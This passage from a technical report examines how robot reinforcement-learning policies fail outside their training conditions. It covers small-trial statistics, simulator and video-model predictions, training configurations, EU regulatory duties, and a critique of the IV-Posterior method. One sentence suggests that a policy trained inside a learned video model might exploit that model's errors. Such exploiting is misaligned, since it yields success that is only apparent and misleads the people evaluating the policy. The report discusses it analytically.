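As an alternative, Dai and colleagues tried wider randomisation in simulation, with payloads of up to 20 kilograms and friction down to 0.05. The policy scored zero in both conditions, although both were inside its training range. It had learned to stay stable by crouching and walking on its knees. The researchers counted this as failure, though it might have been acceptable to a user who only needed the load moved.

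In *TTT-Parkour*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a PPO-trained policy on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot had to cross 13 obstacle courses built from wedges, stakes, boxes, trapezoids and narrow beams, with five trials on each. Most of the courses' individual dimensions overlapped with those in training, but the shapes, placements and combinations were new. The policy failed every trial on most of the difficult courses. Comparing each dimension separately with its training range would not have predicted such poor results.

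Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate copy of the policy for each course, in a simulator that contained a scan of that course. Scanning and fine-tuning together took about ten minutes for most courses, and success rose above 60 per cent on most of the complex ones.

Results for manipulation are more encouraging. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RL-100*, trained policies first by imitation of human demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning on the physical robots, so their results don't belong to reinforcement learning alone. Under normal conditions the finished policies succeeded in every one of 1,000 trials. Without any retraining, success was:

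- 100 per cent when pushing a block on a surface with different friction, and 80 per cent with other objects in the way
- 100 per cent when bowling on a changed surface
- 90 per cent when pouring water instead of nuts
- 80 per cent when folding a towel of an unfamiliar shape
- 90 per cent when folding a box of an unfamiliar shape that lay at an unusual angle.

This is much better than the grasping arm's performance, but the comparison doesn't show that the newer policies tolerate more change. Julian and colleagues increased each change until the policy failed, whereas Lei and colleagues report a fixed set of variations.

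*A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) tests robot hands that use scissors and screwdrivers. The researchers moved the object by up to 5 centimetres and turned it by up to 30 degrees from its position in the demonstrations. The policies succeeded in 8, 10 and 9 of 10 trials on three tasks. Training had included artificially varied data, so it may have covered some of these positions even though the demonstrations did not.

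Five or ten trials leave a policy's true success rate very uncertain. A policy that succeeds 55 per cent of the time has about a one in 20 chance of passing five trials in a row, and one that succeeds 45 per cent of the time has the same chance of failing all five. A few trials can still show that two conditions differ if the difference is large.

### Why causes are hard to separate

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy that folds shirts with two robot arms. It learned by imitation, but the statistical problem is the same for any policy. It succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four carefully matched starting conditions. After the laboratory was reorganised, the researchers ran it twice more from each starting condition, and it failed all eight times.

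An exact test gives the probability of such a result if the reorganisation made no difference. There were 28 runs in total, 13 successes and 15 failures. If nothing had changed, any eight of the 28 were equally likely to be the eight that came last. There are 3,108,105 ways to choose eight runs from 28, and 6,435 ways to choose eight from the 15 failures. The probability that all eight later runs fail is therefore

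6,435 / 3,108,105 ≈ 0.002.

This is a one-sided p-value, because it counts only results that are as bad for the later runs as the one observed.

The calculation treats all starting conditions alike, but some were much easier than others. From each of two starting conditions, the policy succeeded in all five earlier runs and then failed both later ones. If the order of the runs made no difference, the chance that the two failures would be the last two of seven runs is 1 in 21. The chance of this happening for both starting conditions is 1 in 441, which is again about 0.002, using only half of the runs.

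Something had clearly changed, but the test can't identify what. The only information it uses about conditions is whether a run came before or after the reorganisation. A moved camera, different light, a new background or a slightly shifted arm would all give the same 0.002, and so would a worn gripper unrelated to the reorganisation. To find the cause, the researchers would have to restore one thing at a time and alternate between the old and new settings within a session.

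On Dai and colleagues' oiled floor, one policy succeeded in none of five trials and the other in all five. By the same test, this difference would happen by chance once in 252 times. The researchers had changed the policy on purpose, so the likely cause is clearer here.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend a similar precaution for comparing policies: mixing their runs within one session and not telling the evaluator which policy is running. They also recommend defining success in writing. Three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down, and they disagreed about whether the robot had succeeded.

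#### Changing the room without changing the image

*RoboSnap* (2026) alters a real scene in six ways, one at a time, such as by moving the object, changing the camera's viewpoint or turning off the room light.

Dimming the lights may change a policy's input less than it seems. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) ran four imitation-trained policies on a small arm in normal light and then with about one-eleventh as much. They succeeded in 20 of 40 runs in normal light and 19 of 40 in dim light. However, the front camera's images were only 3 per cent darker and the wrist camera's 19 per cent darker, most likely because both cameras adjusted their exposure automatically. The test therefore gives almost no information about how the policies would handle dark images.

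The dim runs also took place a day after the bright ones, with light of a different colour and direction. Each policy had only ten runs at each light level, which is very few. Cowling calculates that a fall in success rate from 70 to 40 per cent would go undetected about 88 per cent of the time. When he accidentally repeated one set of ten runs, the policy again succeeded seven times, but the outcome matched at only six of the ten object positions.

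A small change in camera angle can reduce a policy's success far more than a large change in lighting. In *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026), cutting the light to about a tenth of its original level lowered the success of another imitation-trained policy from 49 to 46 of 50 trials, while rotating the camera view by about 13 degrees lowered it from 49 to 11. In the reorganised laboratory, somebody may have knocked the camera while moving furniture, so its position would be reasonable to check first, though this is only a guess.

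#### Hidden causes and broken parts

An engineer can try to infer the cause of a failure from the robot's movements, but may get it badly wrong. Dai and colleagues tried this in a simulator where they had set the floor's friction to 0.25. The standard fitting method estimated 0.89, and a policy trained for that value failed every time. On a real floor, they wouldn't have known the true value and so couldn't have checked the estimate against it.

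Some failures begin in the hardware. *Around the World* (2026) tested whether a 270-gram four-legged robot could recover after researchers dropped or threw it. The robot was walking steadily within five seconds in 24 of 30 trials. The six failures included a motor that cut out, a dislodged battery contact and a drive belt that slipped by a tooth. It isn't obvious whether these count as policy failures. The robot can't walk without battery power under any policy, but a policy that made it land more softly might dislodge the contact less often.

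To protect the robot, the researchers dropped it from only 20 to 30 centimetres, although training had included drops from up to half a metre. They also tested three foot shapes that had not appeared in training. On rubber, the error in forward speed was almost the same with spiked feet as with the rounded feet used in training, but on artificial turf it was more than twice as large. This pattern is weak evidence because each shape had only three trials on each surface.

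### Whether simulated tests predict real ones

Simulated trials take little effort to run, so it would help to know how closely their results match those of physical trials. The next table compares the two sets of results for the policies of Dai and colleagues and of Zhu and colleagues. The biped's policy is the original one, and each humanoid policy was fine-tuned for its course.

| Robot and condition | Simulated success | Physical successes |
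|---|---|---|
| Biped, 15 kg payload | 3% | 0 of 5 |
| Biped, slippery floor | 54% | 0 of 5 |
| Humanoid, wedges | 99.9% | 5 of 5 |
| Humanoid, stakes | 100.0% | 4 of 5 |
| Humanoid, narrow beam | 100.0% | 4 of 5 |
| Humanoid, trapezoids | 100.0% | 4 of 5 |

The simulated and physical results differ most on the slippery floor, but they don't measure quite the same thing. The friction of the oiled sheet may not match the simulated 0.25. Success in simulation also means completing a ten-second segment without failure. If a physical trial lasted 50 seconds, the robot would have to complete five such segments in a row, and at 54 per cent each it would do so less than 5 per cent of the time.

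Simulation overestimated the humanoid's success. The robot failed three of 20 physical trials, and at the simulated failure rates the chance of that would be less than one in a million. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to hardware instabilities. Simulation better predicted the original policy's failures. That policy's simulated success rate was below 10 per cent on nine of the 13 courses, including the wedges, stakes and trapezoids on which it failed in physical tests.

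The accuracy of the simulated course also matters. Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuned policies succeeded in 17 of 20 physical trials when the team built the simulated courses from depth-camera scans, but in only 6 of 20 on the same four courses when the team built the simulations by hand. The researchers attribute the drop to hand-built geometry that was too perfect.

#### Predictions from a video model

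A newer approach replaces the physics simulator with a model that generates video. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (December 2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot data. The fine-tuned model takes the current camera images and the robot's planned movements and generates the images that should follow. The policy responds to those images with new movements, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. A person then watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

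The researchers created shifted conditions by using an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They then set up the same scenes physically. For their best policy, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 across the kinds of change. The model correctly predicted that soft toys would do the least harm and unfamiliar objects the most. The whole study used more than 1,600 physical trials.

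However, the study covered only four kinds of change. If the correlation was calculated from only those four points, unrelated numbers would produce one at least this strong, positive or negative, about 14 per cent of the time. The study's other comparisons, between different policies under the same change, make a chance result less likely, though they were weakest for unfamiliar objects, where every policy did badly.

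The predicted success rates were also too low, and a correlation doesn't reveal that kind of error. Suppose the real rates under four conditions are 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent, and the predictions are 50, 40, 30 and 20. The correlation is 1. If the policy must succeed 75 per cent of the time, two of the conditions belong to the working region, but the predictions would exclude all four. The video model is therefore more useful for deciding which conditions to test first than for drawing the boundary of the working region.

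Generated videos can also reveal particular failures. In one, the robot reached for a red block and touched a person's hand, and the researchers reproduced the behaviour with physical props. But the video model sometimes makes objects appear from nowhere, and it has trouble simulating contact between the gripper and small objects.

The policies in this study learned from demonstrations by people controlling the robots remotely, not by reinforcement learning. The agreement might be worse for a policy trained by reinforcement learning inside the same model, since it might exploit the model's errors, as Gu and colleagues suspected of their driving policy. Such errors can be large. Dai and colleagues trained a model on data from a single walking policy, and it predicted steady walking for another policy that collapsed immediately in a detailed physics simulator. With training data from many different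 policies, the predictions followed the simulator closely.

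## Finding out what a policy was trained and declared for

Physical trials are slow, so an engineer normally starts with whatever the developer has written down. This may include the declared conditions and a *training configuration*, which lists the simulator's settings. Both are evidence only of what the developer intended. For example, a software bug can hold friction constant in the simulator even though the configuration gives a range.

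### Reading a training configuration

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, introduced Rapid Motor Adaptation, the method that Xu and colleagues later compared with their own. They used PPO to train a walking policy for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kilograms, and published these ranges:

| Parameter | Training | Simulated test |
|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0.05 to 4.5 | 0.04 to 6.0 |
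| Payload | 0 to 6 kg | 0 to 7 kg |
| Motor strength (1 = normal) | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.88 to 1.22 |
| Centre of mass | ±0.15 cm | ±0.18 cm |
| Position gain of the joint controller | 50 to 60 | 45 to 65 |
| Damping gain of the joint controller | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Chance of new values at each step | 0.004 | 0.01 |

Rubber on concrete has a friction coefficient of about 1.0, so the training range runs from something like ice to a surface far stickier than most floors. The table gives the end points but not how often each value came up. If the simulator drew values evenly, only 10 per cent were below 0.5 and 79 per cent were above 1.0. If it drew them on a logarithmic scale, as Peng and colleagues did, 51 per cent were below 0.5, and the policy trained on slippery floors about five times as often.

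The same robot has three different payload figures. The manufacturer advertises 5 kilograms, training went up to 6, and the physical robot carried 12 kilograms over 3 metres with what Kumar and colleagues call a high success rate, in a test with five trials per method. The manufacturer's figure applies to the robot with its own controller, so it isn't a declaration about this policy. Still, neither 5 nor 6 kilograms would have been a good estimate of the payload at which the policy stops working.

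A training range can also overstate where a policy works reliably. In simulation, the policy succeeded in 73.5 per cent of episodes drawn from the test ranges, which are mostly only slightly wider than the training ranges. The tests were probably harder because the parameters changed about once a second, compared with once every 2.5 seconds in training.

Motor strength varied by 10 per cent either way. Nie and colleagues explain that this kind of variation simulates motors that deliver slightly more or less torque than the policy commands. A 10 per cent range would cover a little wear, but not a failed motor.

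Delay has no row in the table, so an engineer should assume the policy was not trained with it unless the code shows otherwise. Newer configurations often include delay, but the units can be ambiguous. In *KiRAS* (2026), which trains a small four-legged robot, the delay is up to three 5-millisecond simulation steps, or 15 milliseconds. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an action latency of 3 to 8 "steps". If these are 5-millisecond simulation steps, the delay is 15 to 40 milliseconds. If they are the policy's own 20-millisecond steps, it is 60 to 160 milliseconds. Either way, the policy never trained without delay, so a robot with unusually fast electronics would be outside its training range.

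Published configurations can contain mistakes too. Read literally, the centre-of-mass row allows a shift of 1.5 millimetres, which someone could exceed without noticing by strapping a load to the robot's back. Kumar and colleagues also give a simulation step of 0.025 seconds, which is longer than the 0.01 seconds between the policy's actions. At least one of these figures is probably a misprint, and the only way to confirm this would be to check the code.

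### What the ranges leave out

Conditions that the simulator held constant don't appear in a table of ranges. Kumar and colleagues generated all their terrain at one level of difficulty, without stairs, and rewarded forward speed only up to 0.35 metres per second. They ended an episode early if the body rolled by more than 23 degrees or pitched by more than 11. If the body stays parallel to the ground, the policy can't have been trained to walk straight up or down slopes steeper than 11 degrees.

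A policy may still succeed in conditions it was not trained for. The robot succeeded in 70 per cent of trials on the stairs of a hiking trail. The humanoid policy in *SSR* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise crossed a 90-centimetre gap and a 45-centimetre platform in simulation, both harder than those used in training.

Ranges also don't show how parameters vary together. Kumar and colleagues' simulator has a separate strength value for each of the 12 motors, but the table has a single row for all of them. Suppose a low battery brings every motor down to between 0.90 and 0.92, the weakest tenth of the range. The chance of this in any one draw was one in ten if the simulator drew one value for all the motors, but one in a trillion if it drew 12 independent values. Training lasted 1.2 billion steps, which gives about 5 million changes of parameters. With independent draws, training would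 therefore almost certainly never have included a low battery, even though every motor's strength was within its range.

Some conditions may have come up too rarely in training to teach the policy much. Kumar and colleagues increased the variation in mass, friction and motor strength gradually, so the most extreme values appeared only late in training. Early falls also reduce the experience a policy gets of a condition. If a robot falls after 50 steps on ice but walks for 1,000 steps on concrete, an episode on ice supplies one-twentieth as much experience.

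A wide training range may reflect the developer's uncertainty about the robot rather than its intended use. *Loco-Loco-RL* (2026) varies a humanoid's joint properties by 50 per cent either way to avoid modelling its actuators beforehand. This doesn't mean the robot is intended to walk with half its normal torque. *CAP* (2026), another humanoid study, varies torso payload from −5 to 5 kilograms. A negative payload can account for a real torso that is lighter than the simulated one. *CAP* also varies ground friction down to zero, although no policy could start walking on a frictionless floor. Simulators often combine the friction values of the foot and the ground, for example by averaging them, so the contact itself may never have been frictionless.

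### Declared conditions, from roads to robots

The term *operational design domain* (ODD) comes from driving. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses it to mean the conditions in which a driving system is designed to function, such as certain roads, weather or times of day. ISO 34503, published in 2023, groups these conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic.

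*From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) describes a second use of the operational design domain (ODD), in which a vehicle should detect when it has left its ODD and then reach a safe state. This requires the ODD to be defined by conditions the machine can sense. A walking robot cannot measure friction directly, so "friction above 0.4" is little use for triggering a stop unless the robot can estimate friction before it falls.

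In aviation, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) gives each layer of a system its own ODD, derived from the conditions for the whole product. The same approach would suit robots. If a manufacturer sold a robot for indoor warehouses, those conditions would set a range of light levels for the camera and a range of friction for the walking policy. Someone would then have to show that a wet warehouse floor stays within that friction range.

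For robot arms, *ROBOGATE* (2026) lists eight conditions under which a pick-and-place policy must operate. They include friction from 0.05 to 1.2, object mass from 0.05 to 2 kilograms, object size from 2 to 12 centimetres and up to five obstacles. The list is easy to check, but it doesn't rule out any combination of these values. If the friction value applies where two fingers grip the object, each finger must press with about 196 newtons to hold 2 kilograms at a friction of 0.05. Many small grippers can't press that hard, so a developer who declared the full list for one of them would be promising something no policy could do.

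A declaration also has to identify the policy it covers. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) makes this point about vision-language-action policies, which take written instructions and usually learn by imitation. Two robots can run identical networks but scale the outputs differently when converting them into movements, and they should then count as running different policies. The same applies to Kumar and colleagues' policy, which outputs target joint angles. A separate controller turns these into torques, and its damping gain on the physical robot was 0.8, the top of the training range. Raising the gain slightly would take the policy outside that range without changing the network.

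### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The definition covers what the provider says in sales material, instructions and technical documentation, so a promotional video of a robot climbing wet stairs could become part of what the developer has declared. For high-risk systems, Article 13 of the 2024 text requires instructions that give the intended purpose, the tested level of accuracy and robustness, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level.

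The second law is the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (consolidated version, 2026). It requires manufacturers to determine a machine's limits, including its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and to provide instructions that describe the intended use and warn against misuse that experience has shown to be likely. The older Machinery Directive, which remains in force until the Regulation applies, also requires a description of intended use.

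In July 2026, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus changed how the AI Act applies to machines with certain AI safety components. The Act's high-risk requirements would have applied to these machines directly. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead write those requirements into the Machinery Regulation through further legal acts. The requirements include the whole part of the AI Act that contains Article 13, so the duty to provide detailed instructions should reappear in machinery law.

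| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to stand-alone systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties apply to AI safety components in products that the AI Act still covers directly |

The first date comes from Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, lists the correction that moved the Machinery Regulation from 14 to 20 January. The date for stand-alone systems appears in the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

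The provider's own description can affect which duties apply. According to recital 7 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended solely for automation or better performance. Recitals guide interpretation, and the binding definition is in Article 3 of the AI Act. On the recital's wording, a policy that keeps an arm away from people would have a safety function, while one that only moves boxes might not, even though a dropped box can injure someone. A provider may therefore have a legal reason to describe a policy's purpose narrowly, so an engineer shouldn't treat that description as a complete account of the risks.

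Neither law specifies which physical conditions, such as friction or delay, a manufacturer must describe. A manufacturer could state the intended use as "indoor transport on level floors" and leave the buyer to guess whether that includes polished tiles.

### A checklist for declarations

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) offers a more systematic list, called ★-Gen. It starts from a base task, such as putting a carrot on a plate, and classifies each change by how it affects the policy's inputs or required outputs. A change is *visual* if it alters the initial camera images, *semantic* if it alters the written instruction, and *behavioural* if an expert would have to act differently. A change can belong to more than one category. The taxonomy divides these categories into 22 more specific kinds of variation, called axes.

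Eleven of the axes involve the written instruction, so only the other eleven apply to a policy that doesn't take instructions. The next table uses some of these for the invented pushing policy from the start of the report, with further invented details. The last row is not part of ★-Gen.

| Kind of variation | Training range | Declared conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Visual scene | plain grey table | plain table of any colour |
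| Camera viewpoint | one fixed position | within 1 cm of that position |
| Hidden object properties | puck mass 0.1 to 0.4 kg | puck mass 0.1 to 0.4 kg |
| Hidden scene properties | friction 0.2 to 0.6 | friction 0.4 to 1.0 |
| Object positions | 30 cm square | 30 cm square |
| Object size and shape | one round puck | the supplied puck only |
| Robot body | one arm model | same model and controller settings |
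| Action delay | 0 to 20 ms | up to 40 ms |

Comparing the training conditions with the declared ones shows where the developer is relying on generalisation. Table colour, camera position, high friction and long delays need tests because the declaration extends beyond the training conditions for each.

The ★-Gen taxonomy has no obvious category for delay, weak motors or noisy joint sensors, which matter a lot to reinforcement-learning policies. It does cover hidden mass and friction, but researchers seldom test them. Only two of the 15 earlier benchmarks, datasets and policy studies that Gao and colleagues compare include hidden changes to an object, and their benchmark on the open Bridge V2 platform omits such changes. The taxonomy also considers one change at a time, so a declaration based on it would need an extra line for combinations, such as the heaviest puck on the stickiest table.

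### Inferring training conditions from behaviour

If the records are missing, the policy's behaviour may still give clues about its training. Suppose a policy always sends a puck off at 2 metres per second towards a target 0.5 metres away. A sliding puck travels v²/(2μg), where v is its starting speed, μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity, so it stops at the target if μ is about 0.41. If the puck overshoots on a real table with a friction coefficient of 0.2, the policy may have learned on a table with more friction.

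Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a general version of this reasoning to explain people's mistakes. They assume that someone chooses action a in state s with probability

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′),

where the sum is over all available actions a′, and that

Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ], with s′ drawn from T.

Here R is the reward, V(s) is the logarithm of the sum in the first equation, γ is the weight on later rewards, and T is the person's idea of how actions change the world. The method searches for the T that makes the observed actions most probable, while a penalty keeps the second equation approximately true.

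The reward has to be known. If the target in the puck example were really 1 metre away, the same hit would imply a friction of 0.2. One task is not enough on its own, because a T in which every action leads straight to the goal can explain almost any behaviour. Reddy and colleagues deal with this by using several tasks with different known rewards, or by assuming that the real dynamics are known and that T resembles them.

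The method recovered T accurately in simulations where the researchers had chosen T. They then tested it on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players' actions fitted a slower version of the game than the real one. When the software used this estimate to correct their actions, the players landed more often and crashed less. This supports the estimate indirectly, since nobody could check what the players believed. In the continuous tasks, the models of T had at most seven parameters, far fewer than the 95 that Peng and colleagues randomised.

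Reddy and colleagues did not test the method on trained robot policies, and domain randomisation would make its results harder to interpret. Suppose the puck policy had trained on friction values spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.6, could not tell which value applied, and had learned to minimise the average squared distance from the target. It would hit the puck as if friction were always 0.33. The method could recover 0.33, but not the range used in training. An engineer would learn even less from a policy that adapts to each table, because its behaviour would suit whichever table they used for the test.

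In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied whether a trained policy could reveal private information, such as the floor plan of a building where a robot navigates. They trained agents on 7 × 7 grid maps, with each agent sensing the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions. An attacker could query the policy but not inspect its parameters. A search program then proposed maps, found the best policy for each one and kept the maps whose policies acted most like the target policy.

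The attack recovered an average of 95.8 per cent of the squares, or about 47 of 49, for agents that choose actions at random with learned probabilities, and 89.6 per cent for agents that always choose the same action in the same situation. Random guessing with a similar amount of computing time recovered 68.6 and 61.3 per cent respectively, so the policies revealed a lot, but less than the first two figures suggest. The attacker also knew the reward, the goal's position and several layout rules, such as that walls are one square thick.

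A second method is closer to what an engineer would need to identify the friction or mass a policy was trained with. Pan and colleagues listed a few candidate environments, trained several *shadow policies* in each, and ran every shadow policy in all the environments. They then fitted a classifier that predicts a policy's training environment from the mean and variance of the policy's rewards.

| Simulated task | Candidate environments | Correct identification | Expected by chance |
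|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 6 | 81.3% | 16.7% |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 82.3% | 16.7% |
| Bipedal walker | 9 | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| Car racing | 5 | 94.3% | 20.0% |

The pattern of a policy's results across environments matters because its best result alone can be misleading. A car-racing policy trained at normal friction did equally well on normal, rough and very rough roads, so its best score would not have shown which friction level it trained at.

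The classifier can only pick from the list of environments it receives, so if the true one is missing, it will still pick one of the others. The shadow policies in these tests had the same type of network and training algorithm as the target. If the target's reward or algorithm differed from theirs, the classifier might mistake that for a difference in physics.

Each of these policies had trained in a single fixed environment. Pan and colleagues expect policies that generalise well to be much harder to trace, which is a problem because most modern robot policies train on ranges of conditions. One could treat whole ranges as candidates. Three possible ranges for each of friction, payload, motor strength and delay would give 81 combinations, and training eight shadow policies for each, the number Pan and colleagues used, would mean training 648 policies. Kumar and colleagues' policy took about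 a day to train on a desktop computer, so training all 648 on one such machine would take nearly two years.

Membership inference may help with policies that learned from stored recordings, as the grasping arm partly did. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests whether particular recorded runs were in a policy's training data, and is more successful with groups of runs than with single ones. An engineer would already need to have the suspected recordings, so the test could help confirm that a policy trained on a particular factory's data, for example, but could not reveal an unknown range of friction.

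## Estimating the working region from a policy's own trials

An engineer with a simulator can find out where a trained policy works by running it under many conditions and recording where it succeeds. This is more direct than studying records of its training, which wouldn't show where the policy works even if they were perfect. Nobody can try every combination of conditions, so the engineer also needs a model to predict what would happen in the untested ones.

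The working region depends on how often the policy succeeds in each condition. IV-Posterior, the method of López-Guevara and colleagues, instead estimates how common each condition is among the policy's successes. These quantities are easy to confuse, but they can rank two policies in opposite orders.

### How IV-Posterior works

The method needs a trained policy, a simulator in which the engineer can set the environment parameters ξ and the starting state s₀, and a reward r for each rollout. It also needs a prior p(s₀, ξ), which determines how often to try each condition at first. López-Guevara and colleagues use a uniform prior over a range for each parameter. They don't use the policy's training records or inspect its network.

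The output is a probability density q(s₀, ξ | r). If success earns a reward of 1, then q(s₀, ξ | 1) describes the conditions a rollout probably had, given that it succeeded. Fitting q means minimising the average, over all rollouts, of

−log q(s₀, ξ | r).

Suppose every successful rollout had a puck mass between 1 and 5. A model that spreads its density evenly from 1 to 20 has a density of 1/19 at each of these masses, so its loss is log 19, or about 2.94. A model that spreads its density evenly from 1 to 5 has a density of 1/4 at each, so its loss is only about 1.39. But if a single success occurred at a mass of 12, the narrower model's loss would be infinite, because its density there is zero. Minimizing the loss therefore concentrates the density as much as the successes allow.

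The shape of q also matters, because conditions such as mass and friction interact, and a separate bell curve for each parameter can't represent this. López-Guevara and colleagues use a *masked autoregressive flow*, which turns a simple distribution into a complicated one. It draws one random number per parameter from a standard bell curve, then shifts and stretches each number in turn. The first becomes, say, the mass. The second becomes the friction, after a neural network calculates its shift and stretch from the mass and the reward. Each later parameter is calculated in the same way from the reward and the parameters before it. The "mask" removes some of the network's connections so that no parameter's shift depends on the parameters after it. Several passes in different orders can produce curved regions and separate clusters.

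The method collects its rollouts in rounds:

1. Draw starting states and environment parameters from the current prior.
2. Run the policy in each of these conditions and calculate the rewards.
3. Add the results to those of all earlier rounds, and fit q to the whole collection.
4. Take a target reward r* from the data, and use q(s₀, ξ | r*) as the prior for the next round.

Later rounds therefore concentrate on conditions where the policy has done well. This saves effort when success is rare, because evenly spread trials would mostly fail.

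The fitted densities can also help a robot choose between policies. Suppose the robot has several policies for the same task and only a rough idea of the object, expressed as a belief β(s₀, ξ). The rule is to choose the policy i with the highest value of

E[ log qᵢ(s₀, ξ | r*) ], with s₀ and ξ drawn from β.

### Pouring, pushing and picking up

The first experiment simulated pouring in a two-dimensional kitchen, with 300 rollouts in each of ten rounds. López-Guevara and colleagues varied the point where the gripper holds the cup, the cup's horizontal and vertical position relative to the other container, and the cup's final angle. The reward was

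exp(2(10x − 9.5)) − 1.

Their paper defines x as the proportion of liquid that lands outside the container, which would give the highest reward for spilling everything. They almost certainly meant the proportion that lands inside. With that correction, the reward is 1.72 if all the liquid goes in, 0 at 95 per cent and −0.63 at 90 per cent.

The fitted distribution had several clusters, each pairing certain container positions with certain grasp points, and the final angle did not matter. This demonstrates the flow well, because separate bell curves would not have captured the pairing. But it shows little about an operating envelope, because no environment parameters varied, and the grasp point and final angle are settings of the pouring motion, which an engineer can choose freely.

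The second experiment is closer to deployment. A simulated arm had to move a puck into a box with a hole at the bottom, using either a pushing policy or a pick-and-place policy. Both were trained with Hindsight Experience Replay, which helps model-free algorithms learn from failures by treating the place where the object ended up as if it had been the goal. The prior covered masses from 1 to 20, two of the puck's dimensions, three kinds of friction and the puck's starting position. Each policy ran 500 rollouts in each of 15 rounds, or 7,500 in total.

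The densities for the two policies differed clearly after seven rounds. The pick-and-place policy succeeded mainly with the lighter pucks, while the pushing policy succeeded mainly with short ones because the box contains an obstacle. López-Guevara and colleagues then sampled 1,000 beliefs about the puck and used the rule to choose a policy for each. They report that the rule earned substantially more reward than choosing at random, though they show the averages only in a chart.

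Random choice is an easy baseline to beat because it earns only the average of what the two policies earn, so always using the better policy would also beat it. The chart includes "always push" and "always pick" as guides, but no method that estimates the success rate directly. The published settings for the beliefs are also puzzling. Each parameter is scaled from 0 to 1, but the settings specify a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 0.7, which puts about 55 per cent of the draws outside that range. The paper mentions rescaling the beliefs to valid ranges but doesn't explain how.

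The study involved no physical robot, so the densities describe success only in the simulator.

### What the density hides

López-Guevara and colleagues don't discuss the following problem. The analysis is this report's own, and the two policies in it are invented.

By Bayes' rule, the density of a condition among successes is

q(ξ | success) = P(success | ξ) p(ξ) / P(success).

The denominator is the policy's overall success rate across the prior. Dividing by it makes the density add up to 1 but also removes information about how often the policy succeeds.

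Suppose puck masses are spread evenly from 1 to 20. Policy A always succeeds. Policy B succeeds 60 per cent of the time for masses from 1 to 5, and never above 5. The robot has to move a puck of mass 3.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate at mass 3 | 100% | 60% |
| Overall success rate, masses 1 to 20 | 100% | 12.6% |
| Density at mass 3 among successes | 1/19 | 1/4 |
| Density × overall success rate ÷ prior density | 100% | 60% |

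The rule selects B because its density, 1/4, is higher than A's, 1/19, so the robot fails four times in ten at a task that A never fails. A's density is lower only because its successes are spread over a wider range. B's density would still be 1/4 if it succeeded only 1 per cent of the time for masses from 1 to 5, because the success rate cancels out.

For an object with known properties, the rule effectively compares each policy's success rate on that object with the same policy's overall success rate. It picks the right policy if both overall rates are equal. Otherwise, it can favour a specialist over a policy that is better at everything, so a good result for one pair of policies is weak evidence that the rule will work for another.

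The logarithm creates a different problem when the robot is unsure of the mass. Suppose the mass could be anywhere from 1 to 6 with equal probability. A's chance of success is then 100 per cent and B's is 48 per cent, but the average log density can still favour B. B can't move a puck heavier than 5, so its true density there is zero, but a fitted flow always gives a small positive number. If that number is 0.001, B's average log density is about −2.5, which is higher than A's −2.9, so B is chosen. If it is one in a million, B's average is about −3.9 and A is chosen. The choice therefore depends on how quickly the fitted curve falls in a region that contains no successes.

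The last row of the table corrects this by multiplying the density by the overall success rate and dividing by the prior, which gives the success rate in each condition. Estimating the overall rate requires no extra rollouts, because the first round comes from the original prior. For B, about 63 of the first 500 would succeed. Even if the density were perfect, the random error in that count would make the recovered 60 per cent uncertain by about 7 percentage points in either direction. The robot could then choose the policy with the highest success rate, averaged over the robot's belief about the conditions.

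A low density also doesn't show where a policy will fail, although López-Guevara and colleagues list answering "Where won't this policy work?" among the uses of their method. Policy A has a density of only 1/19 everywhere, yet it doesn't fail at any mass.

#### Reusing each result as the next prior

Bayes' rule has to use as its prior the distribution from which the rollouts' conditions were sampled. In the second round, that distribution is the first round's q, which already gives more weight to conditions where the policy succeeds. Unless the calculation corrects for this, it counts that extra weight again in every round.

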